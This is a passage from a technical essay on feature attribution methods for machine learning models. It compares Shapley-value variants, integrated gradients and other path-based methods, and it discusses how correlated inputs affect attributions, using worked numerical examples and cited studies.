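where K runs over the sets of k − |S| further inputs and B is the Bernoulli number with index k − |S|. The first Bernoulli numbers after B₀ = 1 are −1/2, 1/6 and 0, and they are the constants that preserve completeness. With k = 1 the result is the ordinary Shapley value. With k = 2, each input's credit is its Shapley value minus half of each pair index it takes part in.

For the four models, k = 2 gives different numbers in every case:

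| Model | x₁ | x₂ | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Half-sum | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

When k equals the number of inputs, as it does here, the n-Shapley values are the interaction terms that the Shapley value divides equally. With a lower limit, they can differ from those terms. For the purchase cost with k = 2, the pairs get 13.75, 3.25 and 24.75, while the amount, price and rate get about 0.08, 43.08 and 1.08. These add up to 86, but changing the amount alone adds 1, not 0.08. The difference arises because the three-factor term of 5.5 has no entry of its own and distorts the others. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this distortion disappears once k is at least as large as the highest order of interaction in the model, provided that the inputs are independent or the value function does not take their correlations into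 account.

Interactions can also come from the data when inputs are correlated. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergy, where inputs contribute more together than separately, from redundancy, where they carry overlapping information, and notes that the Shapley value conflates the two because it divides both evenly.

### How much interaction do real models contain?

Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of interaction in trained classifiers, weighting each term's order by the term's absolute size, so a model without interactions scores 1. For the input explained above, AND scores 2, OR 4/3 and XOR 3/2. They compared an additive model with no interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a case by the most similar cases in the training data. The tasks included predicting income and commuting time from ten facts about people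 in California.

The additive model was fairly accurate on all the datasets. On the more complex ones, some model with interactions was usually slightly better. But the nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the additive model, so trained models can contain far more interaction than good predictions require. This is encouraging for someone who can replace a model with a simpler one, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a complicated model already in use. The comparison also provides little evidence about large neural networks, because it used only four datasets with few inputs.

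High-order terms are numerous and hard to estimate. The value functions in these experiments average over data, so each corner output is an estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, whose only interaction involves a known number of inputs. They estimated a three-way interaction precisely. With up to a million samples per evaluation, they reliably detected a seven-way interaction but could not measure it precisely. Smaller samples produced spurious lower-order interactions.

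Interaction terms also give the reader more to consider. Ten inputs have ten Shapley values, but 55 terms if interactions are limited to pairs and 1,023 if they are not. Bordt and von Luxburg computed their terms by evaluating all 1,024 subsets of the inputs, and each further input doubles that number. Known structure can sometimes reduce the computation, though not the number of interactions a reader may have to consider. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) use a causal graph to find groups of subsets that must have the same value, so a program needs only one evaluation per group. For n inputs, the number of groups ranges from n to 2ⁿ.

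Bordt and von Luxburg shorten the display by drawing one bar per input and colouring its parts by order of interaction. The parts add up to that input's Shapley value. For AND, x₁'s bar would show that all of its credit comes from a positive pair effect, but in a larger model the bars generally don't show which inputs interact with each other.

### Separating interactions inside each credit

A more compact option is to split each Shapley value into what the input adds alone and what interactions contribute. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, derive the formula

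credit of i = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] × I(i, j; T),

where the sum runs over every other input j and every set T that contains neither i nor j, and t is the size of T. The quantity I(i, j; T) is the amount by which i's marginal contribution changes when j joins the inputs in T.

The formula follows from reading one order step by step. If i changed first, it would add v({i}) − v(∅). Each input j that changes before i raises or lowers this contribution. Each such adjustment is weighted by the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before j and i comes after j. In the purchase example, the amount alone adds 1. Its interaction with the price is 11 at the old exchange rate and 16.5 at the new one, and its interaction with the rate is 0.5 at the old price and 6 at the new one. The weighted sum of these interactions is (11 + 0.5)/3 + (16.5 + 6)/6, or about 7.58,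 and adding the 1 gives a credit of about 8.58.

For two inputs, the weight is ½, so x₁'s credit is 0 + ½ for AND, 1 − ½ for OR, ½ + 0 for the half-sum and 1 − 1 for XOR. Reporting the two terms separately for each input therefore distinguishes all four models. In larger models, positive and negative interactions can still cancel within the second term.

Chang and colleagues use the formula for a different purpose. They think that negative interactions make important inputs look unimportant, so they add up only the positive ones. One of their examples has eight inputs that are each 0 or 1:

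max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Changing x₈ alone raises the output by 7, and changing x₄ alone raises it by 4. But x₈ has a Shapley value of 2.5, lower than x₄'s 3.25, because x₈ adds only 1 if x₅, x₆ or x₇ has changed before it. Without the negative interactions, the Shapley values of x₈ and x₄ would be 7 and 4.

A credit of 2.5 understates what x₈ can do, but it fairly reflects how little the output would fall without x₈. Chang and colleagues' rule also does not satisfy completeness. In this example all interactions are negative or zero, so the rule credits each input with what it adds alone, and the eight credits total 32 although the output rises by only 11. For the small models, the rule distinguishes OR from AND but still gives AND the same credits as the half-sum.

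The rule did well when Chang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. They divided each image into 400 patches and restored them in order of credit until the model's output nearly matched its output for the whole image. This took 203 patches on average, compared with 282 for a sampled Shapley value. The test favours rankings that put enough evidence for the original prediction in the first few patches, which helps a method that doesn't penalise overlapping evidence. It can't show which division of credit is better.

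Exact interactions take about n times as much computation as marginal contributions. Chang and colleagues approximate the interactions with gradients, and 30 sampled orders took about three minutes on one graphics processor. They caution against dropping negative interactions in regression problems, where a decrease in the output may be meaningful.

### The minimum instead of the mean

Someone choosing which measurements to collect wants to know whether an input is redundant once all the others are available. The Shapley value is unsuitable for this because it can be positive for a redundant input. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the mean over orders with the minimum.

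One example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome Y, with random noise added at each step. In this example, an input's credit is the reduction in prediction error when that input becomes available.

| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
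| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once X₃ is known, the other two inputs don't help predict Y. The minimum correctly gives credit only to X₃, while the mean gives positive credit to all three inputs.

This works only if an input that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. AND violates it because x₁ adds 0 when it changes first and 1 when it changes last. The minimum for x₁ is therefore 0, even though x₁ is indispensable. OR satisfies the condition, and the minimum of 0 correctly shows that each input is redundant given the other, but dropping both loses the whole output. The minimum can't replace the interaction index because it is (0, 0) for both AND and OR.

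Zheng and Raskutti justify the method for prediction from data by assuming that the outcome doesn't influence any input and that no dependence cancels out exactly. XOR shows why they need the second assumption. If the inputs are two independent fair coin tosses, neither one alone helps predict the output, but together they determine it. Each input's minimum is 0, so the method would discard both.

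Under these assumptions, an input's minimum is zero exactly when its contribution after all the others is zero. One could therefore test only that last contribution, by leaving out the input and refitting the model. The argument for using many orders is that estimates of the last contribution are unstable when inputs are correlated. In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 observations, Zheng and Raskutti found that the minimum over 50 sampled orders selected inputs more accurately than leaving out one at a time. Its selections were also more consistent across simulated datasets, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 to 0.74. Repeating the leave-one-out method on many subsamples removed most of its disadvantage but took much longer to run.

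The results on real data were mixed. For 1,599 red wines, the minimum with a random forest selected alcohol, sulphates and volatile acidity in every round of cross-validation and predicted quality about as well as the leave-one-out method. For California house prices, it kept only income, latitude and longitude. The leave-one-out method kept seven inputs, and its squared prediction error was about 7% lower (0.320 against 0.346), so the minimum had discarded useful information.

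Taking a minimum typically makes a method this cautious, since one low estimate is enough to exclude an input. Zheng and Raskutti report that the method misses relevant inputs when the sample is small or many inputs matter. Sampling more orders can then make this problem worse, so they suggest variants that tolerate a few low results. The method needs no more orders than a sampled Shapley value, but in its basic form it refits the model at each step.

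### The case for one number

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) defends giving each input a single number. It uses the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining" to argue that the importance of the word "not" depends on the words around it. A single measure for a word therefore has to combine its marginal contributions across many contexts, and the Shapley value is a principled way to do so. On this view, averaging accounts for the interactions that methods testing each word alone miss.

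That reply is convincing when the task is to rank inputs or divide a total. It fails when the task is to predict what happens if one input changes back, because the output then falls by 1 for AND, by ½ for the half-sum and not at all for OR. Gosiewska and Biecek describe the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and readability. Showing the spread across orders is a compromise that adds only a bar to each credit and identifies inputs whose interactions need a closer look.

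## Neural networks: the straight path compared with paths along the edges

A neural network that classifies images may take the brightness of 10,000 pixels as its inputs. Averaging over orders would involve 2^10,000 corners, far more than any computer could evaluate. But a pixel can take values between its baseline and its final value, so a path can change all the pixels together, a little at a time, instead of switching them one by one.

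Credit along any path follows the same idea as credit along one order. Let γ(t) be the point that the path has reached at time t, starting from the baseline r at t = 0 and ending at the explained input s at t = 1. In a short time dt, variable i changes by γᵢ′(t) dt. This changes the output by the same amount times ∂ᵢf, the partial derivative with respect to variable i at the current point. Adding up these changes gives

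credit of i = ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.

At each moment, the contributions of all the variables add up to the rate at which the output changes, so the credits satisfy completeness on every path. Sun and Sundararajan point out that the credits depend only on the points the path passes through, not on the speed of travel along it. Their paths are monotone, meaning that no variable reverses direction on the way to its final value.

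Each order is a path of this kind. While x₁ changes along an edge, the other variables stay fixed and get no credit, because their γᵢ′(t) is 0. The integral for x₁ is then an ordinary integral of a derivative, so it equals the output at the end of the edge minus the output at the start. Attributions along edge paths can therefore be computed from the outputs at the corners, without derivatives.

### Integrated gradients

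Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed using the straight line from the baseline to the explained input. On this line, every variable has always covered the same fraction of its distance, and the formula becomes

credit of i = (sᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(r + t(s − r)) dt.

Each variable's attribution is the change in the variable times the average of the model's partial derivative with respect to it along the straight line. The method is called integrated gradients because the gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at a point. Economists already knew it as the Aumann-Shapley method of sharing costs.

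Using only the gradient at the explained input, though simpler, fails if the output has levelled off by then. The 2017 paper gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 by x = 1 and then stays flat. The derivative at 2 is 0, so x, the only variable, would get no credit. The average derivative along the line is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the correct credit of 1.

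Much of the method's appeal is that it needs little computation. The software that trains networks already computes gradients, and one backward pass through the layers gives the partial derivatives for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of calls to the network at 20 to 300. For the image with 10,000 pixels, a single order takes about 10,000 calls, and an average needs many orders. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that hybrid inputs could distort the credits because they may be unlike anything in the training data. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prefer the straight path for a similar reason when no other path has a clear meaning.

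### The area between two paths

With two variables, we can draw the paths on a graph with x₁ across and x₂ up. Suppose that one monotone path runs above another. At any given value of x₁, the two paths are at different heights, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ may differ between them. The difference equals the integral, from the lower height to the upper one, of the mixed partial derivative ∂₁₂f, which measures how quickly the effect of x₁ changes as x₂ rises. Adding up these differences over all values of x₁ gives

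(x₁'s credit on the upper path) − (x₁'s credit on the lower path) = ∬ ∂₁₂f dx₁ dx₂,

where the double integral covers the area between the paths. By completeness, x₂ loses whatever x₁ gains. Ward and colleagues derive this result from Stokes' theorem, which equates an integral around the boundary of a surface with an integral over the surface itself. If the variables don't interact, ∂₁₂f is 0 everywhere and the path makes no difference.

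For the product x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that on any path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁'s credit is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it. A suitable path can therefore produce any split of the output between the two inputs.

The straight path divides the square into two triangles of equal area, so for x₁x₂ it gives each variable ½, the same as the average of the two edge paths. The two methods can disagree if the interaction is stronger in one triangle than in the other. For f = x₁²x₂, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight path is x₁ = x₂ = t. The partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ = 2t² and x₁² = t², and their integrals from 0 to 1 are 2/3 and 1/3.

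| Path | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two edge paths | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight path | 2/3 | 1/3 |

By the area argument, the gap in credit between the straight path and each edge path is the integral of the mixed derivative over the triangle between them. The mixed derivative is 2x₁, which is larger on the right of the square. The lower triangle, between the straight path and the path that changes x₁ first, has height x₁ at each value of x₁. The integral over it is ∫₀¹ 2x₁ × x₁ dx₁ = 2/3, which is the gap between credits of 0 and 2/3. The upper triangle has height 1 − x₁, and the integral over it is ∫₀¹ 2x₁(1 − x₁) dx₁ = 1/3, the gap between 2/3 and 1.

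In practice, a program approximates the integrals with sums over points on the line. With ten equally spaced points, each in the middle of its tenth of the line, the credits for this function are 0.665 and 0.3325. Their sum is 0.9975, and comparing it with the true change of 1 is a convenient way to check whether ten points are enough.

### When the two methods agree

Sun and Sundararajan prove that integrated gradients and the average over orders give the same credits for every baseline and explained input if and only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and single-variable functions.

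The interaction terms show why multilinear functions qualify. If we rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1, an interaction term for k variables is a coefficient m times the product of those variables. On the straight path, the partial derivative of this term with respect to any of them is m × t^(k−1), and the integral is m/k. The straight path therefore splits each term equally, just as averaging over orders does. For the purchase cost, the price at time t is 1 + 11t and the exchange rate is 1 + 0.5t, so the amount's credit is

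∫₀¹ (1 + 11t)(1 + 0.5t) dt = 1 + 11.5/2 + 5.5/3 ≈ 8.58,

which is also its average over the six orders. The theorem in Ward and colleagues does not cover this case, because it only allows products of two variables.

To prove the converse, we can consider two variables at a time. If the methods agree on every rectangle, the mixed derivative must have the same integral over the two triangles formed by each rectangle's diagonal. We can cut a rectangle into four quarters and subtract the result for the two quarters that the diagonal crosses. The upper left and lower right quarters must then have equal integrals. Repeating the comparison with shifted rectangles shows that the mixed derivative is constant in those two variables.

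Agreement for one pair of endpoints is much weaker evidence. For x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂², both methods split the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) equally, because swapping the variables leaves the function unchanged. If x₂ ends at 2 instead, the output rises by 6, and the straight path attributes 8/3 of this to x₁, while the average over orders attributes 3.

For multilinear functions, every monotone path, even a curved one, gives the same credits as some weighted average over orders, by the theorem of Sun and Sundararajan. For example, the area under the curve x₂ = x₁² is 1/3, so for x₁x₂ this path gives the same credits as a weight of 1/3 on changing x₂ first and 2/3 on changing x₁ first.

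Networks are generally not multilinear. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare the methods. Let the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs change gives each input ½, as it does for AND. Sundararajan and colleagues find the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

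The straight path correctly shows that a slightly higher x₂ would not have raised the output, but it doesn't show that the output would fall to 0 if x₂ went back to its baseline value. A small change in the inputs can also move all the credit from one input to the other. If the inputs end at (1, 1.01), x₁ gets all the credit, and if they end at (1, 0.99), x₂ does, although the output is nearly the same. If they end at (1, 1), the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path, so the method can't assign credit.

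The 2017 paper requires only that the function be continuous and have derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas show that this isn't enough for completeness. They add a limit on how steep the function can be and require it to have derivatives at almost every point of the path itself.

### Changing the scale of an input

The straight path also depends on the scale used for each input. Suppose a second analyst records u = x₁² instead of x₁, so x₁²x₂ becomes ux₂. The baseline, the explained input and the model's behaviour are the same, but a straight line in u and x₂ now gives each variable ½. In the original variables, this line is the curve x₂ = x₁², and integrating 2x₁ over the area under the curve again gives ½. The average over orders is ½ on either scale, because the outputs at the corners haven't changed.

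Sun and Sundararajan call this property ordinal invariance. The average has it under any change of scale that keeps the values in the same order. The straight path's attributions stay the same only under changes of unit and zero point, since these keep a straight line straight. Other changes of scale can give almost any attribution. For example, if an analyst replaces x₁ with its ninth root, w, the product x₁x₂ becomes w⁹x₂, and the straight path gives w nine tenths of the credit.

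The logarithmic division of the purchase cost is another example, since it comes from the straight path when a firm records the logarithm of each factor. The cost is not multilinear in the logarithms, so the agreement theorem doesn't apply.

This problem is less serious when the scale has a meaning. If x₁ is a quantity that grows at a steady rate, the credits on its own scale are meaningful. The case for pixel values in an image file is weaker, since they usually aren't proportional to the amount of light. The average over orders avoids the problem only by ignoring everything between the corners, so it gives the same credits for x₁x₂, x₁²x₂ and the smaller of x₁ and x₂ when both go from 0 to 1.

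### From one large step to many small ones

The straight path can also be described as an average over orders in which each variable changes in many small steps. Sun and Sundararajan divide the cube into a grid of smaller cubes and consider random walks along the grid lines from the baseline to the input being explained. As the grid becomes finer, the walks concentrate around the diagonal, so for sufficiently smooth functions the average credit approaches the credit given by the straight path.

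For x₁²x₂, we can calculate how quickly this happens. Divide the change in each variable into m equal steps, and give equal probability to every sequence of the 2m steps. On average, mk/(m + 1) steps of x₂ come before the kth step of x₁. Multiplying the average height of x₂ at each step by the increase in x₁² and adding up the results gives x₁ a credit of

2/3 − 1/(6m).

With one step (m = 1), there are only the two edge paths, and the credit is 1/2. It rises to about 0.583 with two steps, 0.65 with ten and 0.665 with a hundred.

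This limit explains why both methods carry Shapley's name. Aumann and Shapley studied games with a continuum of players, none of whom matters individually, and each variable behaves like a crowd of such players. The choice between the methods depends partly on whether a variable can change in parts. Ward and colleagues compare the average over orders to adding whole players to a sports team, where half a player makes no sense. A path along the edges is natural for a yes-or-no input. But most inputs to machine learning models are continuous, so their intermediate values are at least possible.

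A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. Ward and colleagues use an extension called generalized integrated gradients, which follows the straight path and credits each jump in the output to the input whose threshold the path crosses. If the path crosses several inputs' thresholds at the same point, the method uses the Shapley formula to split the jump among those inputs, based on the outputs in the regions around that point.

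They say that this recovers the Shapley values when a tree models on-off inputs. That is correct for a tree that computes AND with both thresholds at 0.5, where each input gets ½. But if the thresholds are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 for x₂, the path crosses them separately and the output changes only at the second crossing. x₂ then gets all the credit, even though the two trees have the same output for all on-off inputs.

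### Which axioms single out the straight path?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight path in two steps. First, they cited a result from the cost-sharing literature that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same outputs for all inputs get the same credits. Second, they claimed that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry. Under their definition, two variables must get equal credit if swapping them never changes the function and they have the same baseline value and the same final value.

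In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) reject the second part as stated and credit the objection to Lerma and Lucas. The symmetry condition applies only to variables with equal baseline values and equal final values, so a method can satisfy it by following a straight line in those cases and taking any other path when the values differ.

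Serial cost sharing, which Ward and colleagues also discuss, illustrates the problem. It moves all variables at the same speed, and each one stops when it reaches its final value. Variables with the same starting and final values therefore stay equal throughout. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) includes a proof that interchangeable variables then get equal credit, so serial cost sharing preserves symmetry. But its path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) goes diagonally to (1, 1) and then straight up. For x₁²x₂, this path gives x₁ and x₂ credits of 2/3 and 7/3, while the straight path gives them 2 and 1.

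Those serial credits depend on the units. If x₂'s unit is three times as large, its final value is 1 instead of 3, and the serial path becomes a straight line with credits of 2 and 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use affine scale invariance to rule out such methods. The straight path is the only monotone single path that satisfies both this condition and symmetry. One can choose units and zero points so that every variable runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires all the variables to move together, and the path must keep this shape in the original units. They also tried a stronger symmetry condition in place of affine scale invariance, but it was not enough.

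The repaired theorem still doesn't rule out the average over orders, which satisfies both conditions but uses n! paths. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their argument depended on using a single path. The main reason to insist on one path is that it takes less computation, which is irrelevant to how variables should share an interaction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also correct the first part of the argument. The original conditions allow methods like the one that gave a weight of 2 to one order of the purchase factors and −1 to another. This amounts to following the first order, going back along the second and following the first again. To exclude such detours, they add a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative credits if the output never falls along any monotone path. For smooth functions, the remaining methods are weighted averages over monotone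 paths, with weights that may depend on the baseline and the explained input.

Their other theorems single out integrated gradients without assuming one path, so they do exclude the average over orders. One relies on proportionality, which requires each input's credit to be proportional to its value if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Suppose two departments buy 1 and 3 units of the same good, and the total cost is the cube of the number of units. The bill is 64, and proportional shares are 16 and 48. Averaging over the two orders gives 19 and 45, so the first department pays 19 per unit and the second pays 15.

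Another theorem replaces proportionality with symmetric monotonicity. Under this condition, if one variable's partial derivative is never larger than another's, its credit per unit of change can't be larger. In the shared bill, the two derivatives are equal everywhere, so both departments must pay 16 per unit.

These are good reasons to use integrated gradients for identical goods. They are less convincing for a loan model whose inputs are income and age, because a unit of income has no natural equivalent in years of age. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves say that proportionality seems more sensible for cost sharing than for explaining models.

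They also characterize the method by how it divides credit for products of powers, with each variable measured from its baseline. Each variable's share is proportional to its exponent, so x₁ gets two thirds of the credit for x₁²x₂. Together with a continuity condition, this rule determines the credits for all functions that a power series can represent. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, an equal split seems naive to them, and a share of 100/101 for x₁ seems fair. This argument assumes that x₁ is on the right scale, since recording x₁¹⁰⁰ as a single variable would make the split equal. They doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

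### Choosing another path

Recent work on images often keeps the formula and changes the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image, paths that adapt to avoid steep gradients and paths that emphasize regions relevant to the decision. All of them can satisfy completeness, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

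Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose the path that minimizes the total movement of the output, counting rises and falls alike. They tested it on a network that separates two interlocking half-moons of points. The network's output is almost flat except at the boundary between the moons, so points well inside the same moon should get similar credits. Integrated gradients gave some of these points a large positive credit for one coordinate and a large negative credit for the other, while the new method gave much more even results.

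They also tested it on photographs by hiding the pixels with the most credit and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. It did better than the methods they compared it with, including integrated gradients.

The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that the absolute values of the credits add up to the absolute change in output exactly when the path is a shortest one in their sense. The function x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path gives credits of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1.

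The criterion also does not always determine the credits. For x₁²x₂, the output never falls along any monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both edge paths and the straight path are equally short, although x₁'s credit ranges from 0 to 1 across these paths. In practice, Salek and Enguehard use approximations that also penalize steep gradients in other directions, and for images they add a penalty for moving away from the straight line.

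One of their photographs shows black jets, and the baseline is a black image. Integrated gradients gives a black pixel no credit because its value is the same in both images. Their path can give it credit by brightening the pixel and then darkening it again. This may help a reader find the jets, but the credit comes from the detour rather than from any difference between the images. Using a baseline that isn't black would address the cause more directly.

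*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a path that adds the broad structure of an image before its details. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns, ranked by strength. The strongest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the weakest enter last. This is meant to reduce the noise that fine details introduce early on the straight path. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than existing path methods on several image datasets, with little extra computation.

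They prove that if rotating or reflecting an image doesn't affect the classifier, the credits rotate or reflect with the image. The method can still violate the 2017 symmetry condition, which is a different property. One example is a four-pixel image with values 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a black baseline. If the patterns enter strictly one after another, the first brings the top pixels to about 1.17 and 0.72, and the second brings both to 1. For a model that multiplies the two top pixels, their credits are about 0.28 and 0.72, although they have equal values and identical roles.

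Some methods change more than the path. One method compared in *FRInGe* (2026) keeps its path among the images that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. The path runs from a reconstruction of the baseline to a reconstruction of the explained input, and the method averages gradients instead of computing the full path integral. Its credits therefore need not add up to the change in the original model's output.

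It is hard to tell from test scores alone which of these paths is best. None of the tests Sundararajan and colleagues considered could distinguish a poor attribution from a misbehaving model or from the effects of unnatural test images. Kim and colleagues use several kinds of test to reduce this problem, including retraining the network and checking whether the credit falls on the object. They also say the mathematical argument for their path doesn't show that its credits are faithful to the model.

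Explanations often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend reporting the path along with the baseline and the other assumptions behind the credits.

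## A classifier with correlated inputs: corners far from the data

Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from height and weight, with a small child as the baseline and an adult as the explained input. The training data contain many people like each. But one order passes through a corner that combines the child's height with the adult's weight, say 90 cm and 80 kg, and the other passes through a corner that combines the adult's height with the child's weight. No real person is near either corner. The model still gives an output there, but because it had no training data nearby, the output depends on how that type of model extrapolates. Averaging over orders gives this output the same weight as one learned from thousands of cases.

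This happens whenever inputs are correlated. With n inputs, all but two of the 2ⁿ corners are hybrids, and strong correlations can put most of them outside the data.

### Two groups of points on a diagonal

Ward and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2020 with a two-feature classifier. They drw 300 training points from each of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both are stretched along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 0.4 along it and 0.2 across it, so the two features tend to be high or low together. Points are about 500 times rarer around the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) than around (½, ½), the middle of the straight path.

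Each point belongs to class 2 with probability

½ + ½ tanh(8(x₂ − g(x₁))), where g(x₁) = 1 − x₁ − (4x₁ − 2)¹¹.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, so the probability goes from 0 to 1 as x₂ crosses the boundary g(x₁). In the middle of the square, the eleventh power is negligible and the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where both features matter equally. Further out, the eleventh power dominates. The boundary is at x₂ = 2,049 when x₁ = 0 and at x₂ = −2,048 when x₁ = 1, so the class there depends on x₁ alone.

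Ward and colleagues trained an ExtraTrees classifier, which averages many decision trees with partly random thresholds. They explained 20 class 2 points on the diagonal, using each of the 600 training points as a baseline and averaging the credits. They compared the average over orders with generalized integrated gradients, the straight-path method for trees from the previous section. They then added background points scattered uniformly over the region, retrained the classifier, and explained the same 20 points against the same 600 baselines.

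| Background points | x₁'s credit divided by x₂'s, average over orders | Same ratio, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 25 | starts to rise | rises less |
| 100 | more than 2 for some points | little change |
| 200 | as much as 6 | little change |

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to the edge paths running through regions where the classifier has little data, while the straight path stays among the original points. They think the equal credits at the start were partly luck, because trees happened to extrapolate sensibly and another kind of model might not have.

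A single pair of points shows what changed. Take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the explained input, and suppose the classifier outputs 0 and 1 there. If it outputs p at (1, 0) and q at (0, 1), the average over orders gives

x₁: (1 + p − q)/2 and x₂: (1 − p + q)/2.

The credits depend only on the gap p − q. The first classifier was nearly symmetric about the diagonal, so the gap was about 0 and the credits were equal. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a gap of 1/3, and a ratio of 6 to a gap of 5/7. With the true probabilities, p is 1 and q is 0, so x₁ gets all the credit. The classifier learned the true classes in the corners from the background points, and the average over orders moved towards the credits it would give for the true probabilities. Measured against those credits, the later attributions are more accurate than the equal ones at the start.

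The straight path would give about 0.503 and 0.497 for the true probabilities, because it crosses the boundary in the middle, where both features matter equally. Both edge paths cross the boundary while x₁ is changing. More data would therefore not make the two methods agree. The straight path's stability in this experiment is an advantage if the corners are irrelevant to the question, but otherwise its attributions leave out something the classifier has learned.

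There are other reasons for caution. Ward and colleagues worked at Zest AI, which developed generalized integrated gradients. They chose the toy distribution to bring out the difference between the methods, and they show one draw of background points for each sample size. They don't conclude that one method is better.

### Two ways to leave an input out

Another way to handle unrealistic corners is to keep the average over orders but change the value function, the rule that gives the output when only the inputs in a set S are known. Two such rules are common.

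*Reference values.* The inputs in S have their final values, and the others take their values from a baseline or from a set of reference cases, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the reference cases.

With one baseline, this is the model's output at a corner. With several, each input's credit is the mean of its credits under the individual baselines, as in the experiment. Researchers call this rule marginal or interventional.

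*Consistent cases.* The rule averages only over cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the known weight is 80 kg, the average covers only the heights of people who weigh 80 kg. This is called the conditional or observational rule.

The two rules agree if the inputs are independent, but otherwise they can differ a great deal. Suppose that a lender records whether an applicant owns a home twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from the land register (x₂). The records have always agreed, and half of the applicants are owners. One scoring model outputs x₁, and another outputs 11x₁ − 10x₂. They give identical scores to every applicant the lender has ever seen. For a homeowner, whose score is 1 against an average of ½, the credits are:

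| Model | Reference values: x₁, x₂ | Consistent cases: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5½, −5 | ¼, ¼ |

With reference values, the first model's credits correctly show that it ignores the land register. But the second model gets very large credits of opposite sign, which come entirely from applicants whose two records disagree, and no such applicants exist. Averaging over consistent cases removes these applicants, but it also gives half of the first model's credit to the land register, which that model ignores, and it cannot distinguish the two models.

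We can make the gap between the rules as large as we like by replacing 11 and 10 with larger numbers. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem to the same effect and conclude that anyone who reports "the Shapley value" of an input without naming the value function "has reported an underdetermined quantity". Naming the value function would make many published attributions easier to interpret, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a rule.

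### Kumar and colleagues' critique

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar et al. (2020) call this choice a catch-22 because either rule causes serious problems.

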